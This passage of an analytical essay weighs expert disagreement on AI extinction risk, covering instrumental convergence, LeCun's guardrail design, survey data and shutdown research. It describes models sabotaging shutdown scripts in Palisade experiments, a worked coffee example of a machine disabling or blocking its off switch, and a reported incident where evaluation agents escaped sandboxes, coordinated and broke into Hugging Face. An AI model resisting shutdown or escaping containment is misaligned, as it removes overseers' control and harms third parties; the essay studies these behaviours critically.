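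Cho is right that fame doesn't make an expert more accurate. A thousand newspapers that print Hinton's warning add no more evidence than the thousand followers in Goldman's example. But this is a reason to count Hinton only once, not to believe him less than an equally able expert. The same applies to LeCun, whom the press also calls a godfather of AI. Cho was fairly consistent about himself, saying he didn't tell people how he saw the risk because his authority was "not well-calibrated". In the same interview he did say it was incorrect that AI is going to kill us all, but someone can reject that certainty and still think there is a risk.

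### What makes a judgement trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) named this kind of overreach in *Epistemic Trespassing*. An epistemic trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where he lacks competence. Ballantyne's first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. For Ballantyne, competence requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence.

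Pauling is an easy case because he had plainly left chemistry for medicine. Ballantyne is more interested in what he calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from two or more fields. Whether AI could cause human extinction is such a question. One of Ballantyne's own examples is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Answering it takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so anyone who answers confidently from within one of these fields is trespassing on the others.

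An expert who realises that she lacks another field's relevant evidence or skills has a reason to lower her confidence, Ballantyne argues, unless she has a defence. He considers three:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne ignores astrologers on this ground, but he warns that outsiders are often too quick to dismiss a field they don't know.
- Her own field's evidence settles the question. This is rarely plausible while informed people are still arguing about it.
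- Her skills transfer to the other field. Even then, she still needs its evidence.

Ballantyne spends the most time on the last defence, because he expects trespassers to use it most. In an experiment from 1941, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted their aim faster than other boys when the experimenters moved an underwater target to a new depth. The new task closely resembled the old one, and skills often fail to carry over to less similar tasks. For example, Brazilian children who could do the sums for selling peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. Ballantyne therefore wants to see a track record in the new field, much as we'd ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to play some.

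Hinton and Bengio can't easily use any of these defences. Knowledge of biology and politics is clearly relevant to extinction risk, neither man has conclusive evidence, and their prizes don't show that they forecast well. So Ballantyne's principle applies to them, and they should be less confident about extinction than about neural networks.

But trespassing concerns how someone reached his belief, and isn't direct evidence of whether he is right. Medical studies, not Pauling's background in chemistry, showed that his vitamin therapy didn't have the effects he claimed. Ballantyne says that a trespasser should lower her confidence, but not by how much.

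In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. It isn't obvious which field Hinton would be leaving. Fortune (2026) reports that when the Nobel committee called about the physics prize in 2024, he tried to work out the odds that "a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer science" would win it. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must also know how and to whom to defer.

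### Which experts know which part

We can avoid most of the argument about boundaries by dividing the extinction claim into parts and asking who has evidence on each. The table describes the usual route, in which machines escape control. If a person deliberately used AI to kill everyone, the second part would not apply.

| Part of the claim | Fields with relevant evidence | Position of a neural-network researcher |
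|---|---|---|
| Developers build systems that outdo people at most mental work | Machine learning; computer hardware; economics | Strong on what the methods can do, weaker on when |
| The systems pursue goals that nobody intended | Machine learning; AI safety research | Fairly strong, after studying the question |
| People fail to contain or stop them | Computer security; politics; the study of organisations | Mixed |
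| The systems have the means to kill everyone | Biology; medicine; weapons; robotics; supply chains | Weak |
| The parts combine into a particular probability | Forecasting; risk analysis | No special advantage |

The lower rows can change the estimated risk a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hinton's knowledge of neural networks justified a 50 percent probability that the first two parts come true. If the next two then had a 1 percent chance of following, the risk would be 0.5 percent. If they had a 40 percent chance, it would be 20 percent, or 40 times as high. Knowledge of neural networks alone isn't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

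The converts have a good reply, because the rows are not independent. Biologists mostly know how hard it is for people to make a plague. If the first part comes true, the system will be better at biology than they are, so their experience will be a less reliable guide to what it could do. An expert on what machines may learn to do therefore has relevant knowledge about every row. The reply is weaker where the obstacle is physical, since a machine that designs a better power station still needs people or other machines to build it.

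How much competence the converts need also depends on what they claim. Ballantyne thinks people can sometimes be right to investigate a question outside their field even when they shouldn't hold a confident opinion on it. Hinton can say that extinction deserves investigation if he sees just one path to it that nobody has ruled out, but LeCun needs good grounds from several fields for thinking that every path is ruled out, or very nearly so, before he can call the risk negligible. The 2023 statement falls between a call for investigation and a confident opinion. It gives no probability, but it ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which requires some knowledge of both.

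Hinton's own estimates go further than the statement, though he seems to have made the kind of adjustment Ballantyne recommends. *Experts are highly concerned*, an undated page that argues for taking the risk seriously, quotes him as saying that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50 percent but lowers his estimate to between 10 and 20 percent because others disagree. If he has already made that adjustment, a reader who starts from the lower figure and cuts it again because LeCun disagrees has counted some of the dissent twice.

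Ballantyne also recommends working with people from the other fields. Hinton and Bengio did this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science. Their co-authors included the computer security researcher Dawn Song, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The collaboration helps their case less than it might, because people tend to write with those who already agree with them, and other specialists in the same fields may disagree.

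### The dissenters trespass too

LeCun's case against the warnings draws on at least as many fields as the case for them. According to Digital Trends, he told the BBC in June 2023 that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", which is a claim about the psychology of the people who are afraid. His argument about orangutans comes from primatology, and his confidence that companies would abandon an unsafe machine is a prediction about business and politics.

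The most ambitious case of this kind comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. All four are AI researchers, three of them at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, and one of the four also works in neuroscience. They argue, largely from evolutionary biology, that superior intelligence isn't usually what causes one species to wipe out another. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill off three quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. One species eliminates another by competing for the same resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or ruining its environment, and current AI does none of these. AI also depends on humans for its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive.

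Some of this is persuasive. The dependence is real, and Richards and colleagues say only that it holds "for now". They grant that if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous, but they point out that people could see such an economy coming. Their argument is close to a form that Ballantyne allows, in which an expert says what would follow if another field established something.

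The biology is less reassuring than Richards and colleagues suggest. Plants changed the air enough to kill most species without any hostility or plan, so the example also shows that extinction doesn't require a contest for dominance. The claim that a superintelligence would protect us because it needs us is a guess about how such a machine would think, and that reason to protect us would disappear once it no longer needed us. They have no more of a track record on that question than Hinton does.

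Some of the dissenters are better placed to judge certain parts of the question than their general reputation implies. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* recommends giving Melanie Mitchell less weight than the three laureates because her approach to AI, genetic algorithms, has achieved far less than deep learning. That may be a fair reason to discount her views on what neural networks will learn to do, but it's a poor reason to discount her views on whether complex societies can absorb shocks, which is closer to her work on complex systems than to anything the laureates are known for. Ng has less to retract than LeCun because he said only that he could see no route to extinction.

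If both sides have gone outside their field, a reader should give both less weight on the parts they don't know, but that doesn't settle the argument in the sceptics' favour. Suppose she had given Hinton's warning a likelihood ratio of 4 and LeCun's denial a ratio of 1/4, which cancel out. If she now trusts both men less and changes the ratios to 2 and 1/2, they still cancel out, and her estimate is the same as before she heard from either. This helps the sceptics only if that estimate was already close to zero, and they would have to defend it on other grounds. Neither side has left its field when discussing neural networks themselves, so the laureates' disagreement on that subject keeps its full weight.

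### Do the unworried know less?

AI safety researchers have turned the charge around. One of them, Roman Yampolskiy, argues that most AI researchers are experts in a single branch, such as computer vision, and that this doesn't make them experts in AI safety, just as a software developer isn't necessarily an expert in cybersecurity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a version of this by asking 111 AI experts what they believed about the risks and how well they knew the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

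Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and estimated a response rate of about 10 percent. Field also approached about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Field reports that 66.3 percent were academics, 16.3 percent were from industry, 9.3 percent were safety researchers and 8.1 percent were others. Those percentages don't give whole numbers of people in a sample of 111, but they do in a sample of 86, which would include only eight safety researchers.

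Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, then rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had drawn from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. According to the abstract, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the body of the paper gives 77 percent. That is a high level of agreement, but the statement doesn't mention extinction and is easy to agree with. Forty-three percent also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both opinions.

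| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
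| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 27% |

(Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.)

Field checked which answers rose and fell together and found two clusters of opinions. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that we could always switch them off and that the risks were overstated, and they wanted faster development. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In what Field calls the "uncontrollable agent" view, people who believed AIs would have self-preservation drives also tended to worry about catastrophe and prefer caution. These clusters don't show that the respondents themselves divide neatly into two camps.

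The least worried respondents knew the fewest safety concepts. Only 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard the term. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But at most about 25 people were familiar with it, so the 15 percent was three or four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers.

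Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The survey included a small test of this idea, in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on the danger of AI with the wrong goals, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show a real effect. If ignorance were the main cause of unconcern, we'd expect the warnings to have raised concern more, although five minutes of reading is not much exposure.

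The causation could easily run the other way. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is a century off has little reason to read about how it might resist being switched off, while one who is already worried will look for the arguments and learn the vocabulary. Many of the safety researchers presumably chose the field because they were worried. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale for the statement that the risks are overstated, against 3.27 for the academics. A handful of people who know all the terms and are much more worried than everyone else could produce a good part of such a weak correlation. Field also acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

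Knowing a field's vocabulary doesn't show that its claims are true, either. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do. Instrumental convergence is a much more serious idea than anything in astrology, but it still has to be judged by its reasoning, which a person can understand without knowing the name. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well. Vocabulary is an imperfect measure even within machine learning. 43 percent of these experts had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, the standard name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples. The most worried respondents knew slightly less machine learning than the others, as one would expect if few people are expert in every part of a question that spans several fields.

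None of this helps much in weighing the testimony of the prominent dissenters. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell heard Bengio's argument about self-preservation from Bengio himself in Toronto and rejected it. Their lack of concern can't be due to not having heard the argument, though their replies to it may have been inadequate.

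## Judging the charge that capability was mistaken for agency

When Bengio argued in Toronto that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to protect itself, LeCun replied that machines wouldn't inherit the primate urge to dominate. This was a short version of an argument he has made since at least 2019. He thinks the converts see machines becoming more capable and wrongly infer that the machines will begin to want things, above all power. Capability doesn't bring agency with it, so the inference needs a defence.

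### Where the wish to dominate comes from

LeCun made the case most fully with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in a 2019 essay, Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Together with his later work on how to build safe machines, it gives an argument with three premises:

1. The drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence.
2. A machine has only the objectives that engineers give it.
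3. Engineers can build machines that pursue those objectives within fixed safety constraints.

If all three hold, no machine will try to take over unless somebody builds it to, or builds it very carelessly.

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. On this definition, intelligence does not determine what the goal is. In animals, intelligence is tied to particular goals because natural selection favoured creatures that used it to survive and reproduce, and our primate ancestors also used it to rise in a hierarchy. But intelligent animals do not always seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The males are presumably no cleverer than the females, so Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance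 has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks intelligence by itself produces a wish to rule, but the warnings don't depend on such a wish. A herd of elephants with no interest in ruling anybody can still flatten a farmer's maize, because they want the food and don't care about the farmer's plans.

AI might also become subject to evolution. Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026) cites the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think that AI systems capable of evolving might become dangerous long before they reached human-level intelligence. Selection would need systems that copy themselves with variations, some of which spread faster than others. A survival instinct could then evolve without anyone designing it, as ours did.

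### The machine LeCun wants to build

LeCun described his alternative to today's systems in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design, which Meta AI previewed in *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), has six modules. His safety argument rests mostly on the cost module, which computes a single number for each situation. LeCun calls this number the machine's discomfort, and the machine acts to keep it low over the long run.

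The cost module has two parts. Engineers hard-wire the first, the intrinsic cost, and no later learning changes it. It covers things such as damage to the machine, wasted energy and violations of built-in rules. The second part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost so the machine can avoid trouble. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the same design, compares changes in the critic to the influence that culture, norms and other people have on us.

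The machine decides what to do by planning. It estimates the present state of the world and considers a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states those actions would lead to, and the cost module scores those states. The machine then adjusts the sequence to minimize the score, carries out the first action, and starts again. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) still describes planning in much the same way. Somebody specifies a target state, and the machine works out the steps to reach it.

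By the time of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, had divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, and guardrail objectives, which are unchangeable terms that keep it safe. In symbols, the machine looks for the actions that minimise

$$T(s_n) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} G(s_t)$$

Here *s*ₜ is the state the world model predicts after *t* steps, *T* is the task cost of the final state, and *G* is the guardrail cost of each state along the way. A plan that passes through a dangerous state gets a bad score even if it ends well.

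LeCun's design has an advantage over a language model. Engineers shape a language model's behaviour only indirectly, through examples and ratings, while his machine would have an explicit objective and check every plan against it. He calls this safety by design rather than by fine-tuning.

One of the lecture's own examples, though, shows that the premise that machines have only the objectives engineers give them holds only for the final objective. A machine in a New York office has the task of getting to Paris. At the highest level it plans to reach the airport, which becomes the objective for the level below, where it plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. The planner generated these subgoals itself, as any useful planner must. If switching the machine off in the taxi would leave it stuck in New York, a planner that accounts for the switch will give that outcome a bad score too.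 Only the guardrails could then stop it from interfering with the switch.

### No meaning, no intent

Bender can make the same charge without relying on elephants or guardrails. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way to learn meaning. Form is the marks or sounds, and they define meaning as the relation between a form and a communicative intent, which is roughly what a speaker is trying to get across by using the form. A language model in their sense learns only to predict strings of text. The text contains the forms people produced but not the intents behind them, so the model can't learn how the two are related, however much text it receives.

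They illustrate this with a very clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns which messages tend to follow which, cuts the cable, and successfully impersonates one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to offer.

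The argument is a good reason not to take a chatbot's remarks about its own wishes at face value. A model trained on human writing will produce sentences about wanting to live because people write them. The argument is much less reassuring about what AI agents will do, for two reasons.

Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained solely to predict text, and developers now add other kinds of training. LeCun and Manyika describe training in which people rate a model's answers, or developers check whether a program or proof it has written works. The model therefore learns something about the effects of its words. Whether that amounts to meaning in Bender and Koller's sense is debatable, but the text alone did not contain this information.

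A system can choose effective steps towards a goal without intending to communicate anything, as a chess program does when it protects its king.

### Fetching the coffee

Hinton's worry doesn't require the machine to mean anything either. In September 2026, according to NDTV Profit (2026), he warned that an AI might come to want people gone because of subgoals it had worked out itself, with no malicious human involved. His warning applies instrumental convergence, the thesis Bengio had defended in Toronto. Stuart Russell's well-known illustration is a machine that can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

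Suppose engineers tell a machine only to fetch a cup of coffee, and it assigns a value of 1 to delivering the cup and 0 to any other outcome. There is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, so leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.90. Disabling the switch first removes that risk but adds a 1 percent chance of failing to deliver the coffee, which gives an expected value of 0.99. A machine that chooses the option with the higher expected value therefore disables the switch.

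More generally, let *V* be the value of the task, *p* the probability of a shutdown, *r* the probability that interfering with the switch spoils the task, and *k* any penalty that engineers attach to interfering. The machine interferes when

$$V(p - r) > k$$

This formula has no terms for fear, ambition or evolutionary history, but the result depends on the numbers and on what the machine's objective leaves out. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in cases marked as keeping the penalty.

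| What changes | Value of allowing shutdown | Value of preventing it | The machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the basic case) | 0.90 | 0.99 | prevents shutdown |
| Interfering spoils the errand 20 percent of the time | 0.90 | 0.80 | allows shutdown |
| Engineers add a penalty of 0.5 for touching the switch | 0.90 | 0.49 | allows shutdown |
| Same penalty, but a shutdown would cost ten cups | 9.00 | 9.40 | prevents shutdown |
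| Same penalty, but locking the kitchen door also keeps people from the switch | 0.90 | 0.99 | prevents shutdown |
| People switch the machine off only when the coffee would do harm worth −1, and it knows this | 0.90 | 0.79 | allows shutdown |

The penalty in the third row is the kind of safeguard LeCun has in mind. It works for one cup but fails for six or more, because the penalty is fixed while the reward grows with the number of cups. Engineers could fix that with an absolute prohibition or an enormous penalty, but neither would help with the locked door. They wanted people to be able to use the switch but penalised the machine only for touching it, and the machine found a way to keep people from using the switch without touching it.

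The last row reflects Russell's proposal, in which the machine is unsure what people want and treats their attempt to switch it off as information. A machine that thinks people know something it doesn't has a reason to let them stop it. That reason weakens if the machine becomes confident that it knows better.

Some machines never do this calculation, either because they don't know they have a switch or because they act from habit without predicting outcomes. The coffee example is still enough to refute the claim that self-protection requires an evolved instinct, but how often real systems will meet the example's conditions is an empirical question.

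### LeCun, Russell, Zador and Bengio in 2019

LeCun had heard this argument long before the 2023 warnings. When he shared his essay with Zador on Facebook, Russell and Bengio joined the discussion underneath it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread. Russell gave a harsher version of the coffee example, in which the machine can press a button that switches off the human. Pressing it costs nothing, so *r* and *k* are both zero and the machine presses it however small the chance of a shutdown. Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and he gave five answers:

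- Once the coffee has arrived, the machine has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent engineers would include a way of adding new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour.
- Physics limits even a superintelligent machine, which would be as open to physical attack as people are to viruses.
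- A second machine built solely to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

None of these disputes Russell's mathematics. LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but that it would matter only if people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. That is a considerable retreat from the essay, which reassured readers that machines have no survival instinct. In the thread, LeCun relied instead on the competence of the people who build them.

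The answer about the delivered coffee is correct for a single errand. It doesn't cover a machine told to keep an office supplied, or to make as much money as possible, because those tasks never finish. Bengio inferred from Russell's reaction that the second machine could have the same flaw as the first, and would also be armed. LeCun said he was thinking of police rather than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over other AI systems. Someone would still have to specify the machine police force's objective correctly.

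Zador instead asked why anyone would suppose that killing the human was the robot's best solution. He argued that killing people is risky, because they retaliate and might build machines to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore that risk would have endless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its switch. He compared the killer robot to somebody who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638.

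Zador has a point about extinction, since the second row of the table shows that the machine leaves people alone when interfering is risky enough. But the force field also prevents anybody from turning the machine off, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Zador's argument makes it less likely that a machine that escapes control will kill everyone, but it does little to make the escape itself less likely.

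The two sides' most instructive disagreement was about Facebook. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people. LeCun found it unremarkable, since people correct objectives whenever side effects appear, as they do with laws.

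Both descriptions of the episode are accurate. It shows that skilled engineers choose bad objectives and that they can repair them afterwards. The remaining question is whether they will always have the chance to do so. Bengio thought more powerful systems would make each mistake more harmful and leave less time to react. LeCun thought machines would be much easier to correct than people or companies, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly.

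Bengio suspected that part of the dispute was about how much risk to accept. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of solving the problem and Russell was not. If failure meant extinction, the remaining 0.1 percent would be an expected loss of about eight million lives in a world of eight billion. Two people could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether the fear was overblown or the problem urgent.

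*Review of debate on instrumental convergence* argues that everyone in the thread missed the question they should have been debating, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for a machine in the real world, or that training produces machines that seek it. Russell had built a case where the probability was 1, and Zador guessed that such cases were vanishingly rare, but neither gave a way of counting them, and the thread never got as far as estimating a probability.

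LeCun's best reply in the thread was that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, he said, and it then carried out its task without using that objective, so it had no way to depart from what it had learned. Without at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, the people in the thread were arguing about the sex of angels. This was fair in 2019. But in 2022 he published such a design himself, for a machine that searches for the best plan each time it acts. That machine fits Russell's example much better than the systems LeCun was defending.

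### The part of the design that is missing

The safety of LeCun's machine depends on what engineers write into the intrinsic cost, and he says little about that in his paper. Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on this problem, collected all the paper's specifics about that module in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun suggests giving the machine equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying human company and praise, and finding people's pain unpleasant.

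Byrnes objects that the first group of drives raises the same problem as the coffee example. A machine that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to get control of its own power supply. A curious machine has a reason to prevent people from boring it. He thinks removing these drives wouldn't help much, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell have the same effect, and a machine may not learn well without curiosity.

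The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but nobody knows how to write them down. Byrnes tries one way on LeCun's behalf, in which people watch video from the machine's cameras and score each scene for whether humans nearby are happy, in pain, or praising the machine. Engineers train a network to reproduce those scores, freeze it, and install it in the intrinsic cost. The machine could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin so that they thanked it continually.

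He uses the heroin example to illustrate how the machine's planning works against its own safeguards, not to predict that this would happen. The scoring network learned from ordinary scenes, but a powerful planner searches an enormous range of possible futures for the ones that score best. If the network gives some strange situation far too good a score, the planner is likely to find it. The critic has the same weakness, because it must also score plans unlike anything it was trained on.

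LeCun's insistence on an unchangeable intrinsic cost makes this worse in one respect. He writes that nothing, including outside modification, should alter the module, so that the machine can't drift into bad behaviour. But in 2019 he had relied on people being able to add new terms when the old ones went wrong. The trainable critic doesn't fully reconcile the two ideas, because it predicts the intrinsic cost, and a better critic will predict any mistake in it more accurately. Engineers could presumably replace the module in the next version if the current one didn't stop them.

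Byrnes anticipates the defense that this was a vision paper, that every module in it is vague, and that human brains prove some solution exists. He agrees that a solution is probably possible, but replies that if somebody proposed to engineer a new intelligent species, we wouldn't treat whether it would care about us as a detail to fill in later.

That seems right as a criticism of LeCun's confidence, although it doesn't show that the design would fail. Byrnes accepts many of LeCun's assumptions about how future machines will work, and he has no finished alternative. In his Harvard slides, LeCun proposes solving the alignment problem (getting a machine to pursue what people actually want) through trial and error in sandboxed systems. Engineers solve most problems by trial and error, but here the sandbox has to contain the machine while it is still unsafe.

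### A shutdown test on language models

Language models don't have LeCun's cost module, but developers now connect them to tools and let them work through long tasks unsupervised. Researchers can therefore look for the behaviour that was hypothetical in 2019.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from the non-profit Palisade Research, describes an experiment close to the coffee example. The researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems on a computer and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The models could alter the shutdown script. Several of them, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged it, even when instructed not to interfere. The rate reached 97 percent in some conditions, but it varied greatly with the wording, including how clearly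 the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown and whether the prompt presented shutdown as a matter of the model's survival.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested whether a will to live explained this behavior, using an earlier version of the experiment. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked and found a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be the main task. When they told the model explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, the sabotage stopped. The same wording stopped it in two OpenAI models.

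The results give each side some support. The models resisted shutdown in order to finish their maths problems, so they needed no survival instinct, as Russell had said all along. But a clearer instruction removed the behaviour, much as LeCun would expect a safeguard term to do. The later Palisade paper still found some sabotage under explicit instructions, so clear wording isn't a complete remedy. In both experiments, the researchers also knew exactly which behaviour they needed to forbid.

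Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticize such studies more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI scheming to the 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human traits into what the animals did. They want proper control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming. By that standard, the Palisade result is evidence that models sometimes remove an obstacle to a task, but not that they care about their own existence.

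### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a real company, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. The test environments were supposed to isolate them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

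METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

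LeCun blames the sandboxes and sees no worrying agency in this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," Constantin quotes him as saying. Whether that is true depends on what "asked" covers. OpenAI asked the agents to do well in a hacking evaluation, but as far as METR's account shows, nobody asked them to set up a shared message board or break into another company. The agents chose those steps because they seemed useful for the task.

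LeCun's description is therefore compatible with the converts' fear. A machine that kills the person standing between it and the coffee is also, in his sense, doing what people asked. He argued in 2019 that a dangerous machine would need either an instinct for domination or absurdly careless designers. The agents showed no sign of that instinct. But if OpenAI's engineers were as careless as he says, then one of the world's leading laboratories has met the second condition, which he had thought possible only in a fantasy world.

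Andrew Ng made a similar argument at a summit in New Delhi. He said that what happened came down to "engineering problems to be solved", and he credited OpenAI and others with now taking the security of agents much more seriously. He compared AI to aviation, where engineers can't control aircraft perfectly but have made them steadily safer by finding and fixing problems. 박 quotes LeCun as saying in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

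The July attack fits Ng's picture well, because people survived it, investigated it and learned from it. But aviation became safe through thousands of crashes, and after each one plenty of people were still alive to study the wreckage. The method works for AI as long as engineers learn what to fix from smaller failures before any failure too large to recover from. Ng may well be right that they will, and the July attack is one example of an early warning. It is harder to say whether the remedy for a badly sealed test environment will also work on a much more capable system.

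Ng also objected to treating AI as something with a will of its own. He argued that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". Holding people responsible for their tools is a sensible rule for liability, but how a system behaves is a separate question. The law in many places holds owners responsible when their dogs bite, even though dogs act on their own. Likewise, OpenAI can be fully responsible for an attack that none of its staff chose.

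The incident is also weaker evidence of agency than it appears from the numbers. These agents were in the middle of a hacking test, so breaking into a computer was the kind of thing OpenAI had set them to do, and their mistake was the choice of target. Moving from one target to another is a much smaller step than moving from fetching coffee to disabling an off switch. About 500 of the agents didn't join in, so the attack doesn't sound like a strategy that every goal-directed system is bound to discover, although some of those agents may never have seen the messages. METR's finding about motive concerns the scorer and doesn't suggest that the agents attacked to survive or to gain lasting power.

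The attack should probably not move a reader very far between LeCun's view and Hinton's, because such an event is fairly likely under both. Someone who thinks that agents will take harmful shortcuts expects trouble when the test environment is insecure, and so does someone who thinks that laboratories are bad at cybersecurity. The two views differ about what happens next. If LeCun and Ng are right, incidents of this kind should become rare once laboratories have repaired their test environments. If more capable agents keep escaping environments that competent security engineers have checked, bad engineering will look less and less adequate as an explanation.

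The attack bears more directly on two steps in the case for extinction, because it shows that AI systems can pursue harmful subgoals nobody intended and that a leading laboratory can fail to contain them. It doesn't show whether such systems could acquire the means to kill everyone, or would have any reason to. A break-in at a software company also doesn't affect Melanie Mitchell's point that a complex society has many layers of protection. The attack does weaken the argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator", because 700 agents with no known wish to dominate anybody did real harm while trying to understand a test.

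## Judging the charge of industry influence

Ng and LeCun think the extinction warnings are mistaken and that money helps explain why people hear so many of them. In New Delhi in October 2026, Ng said that frightening claims bring companies publicity, convince investors that the technology must be powerful, and help persuade governments to block freely available models. "It's been great PR," NDTV Profit quotes him as saying.

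Critics of the warnings tend to run three accusations together:

1. Companies spread fear to win rules that shut out their competitors.
2. Companies spread fear because it advertises their products and attracts investors.
3. Companies with such motives make use of scientists who are sincerely afraid.

A reader should ignore a company head who warns of extinction only to win favorable rules or customers. The charge involving sincere scientists is much milder. Critics who make it accept that Hinton and Bengio mean what they say and object only to how companies use their words, which is no reason to believe the two men less.

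### The dispute of October 2023

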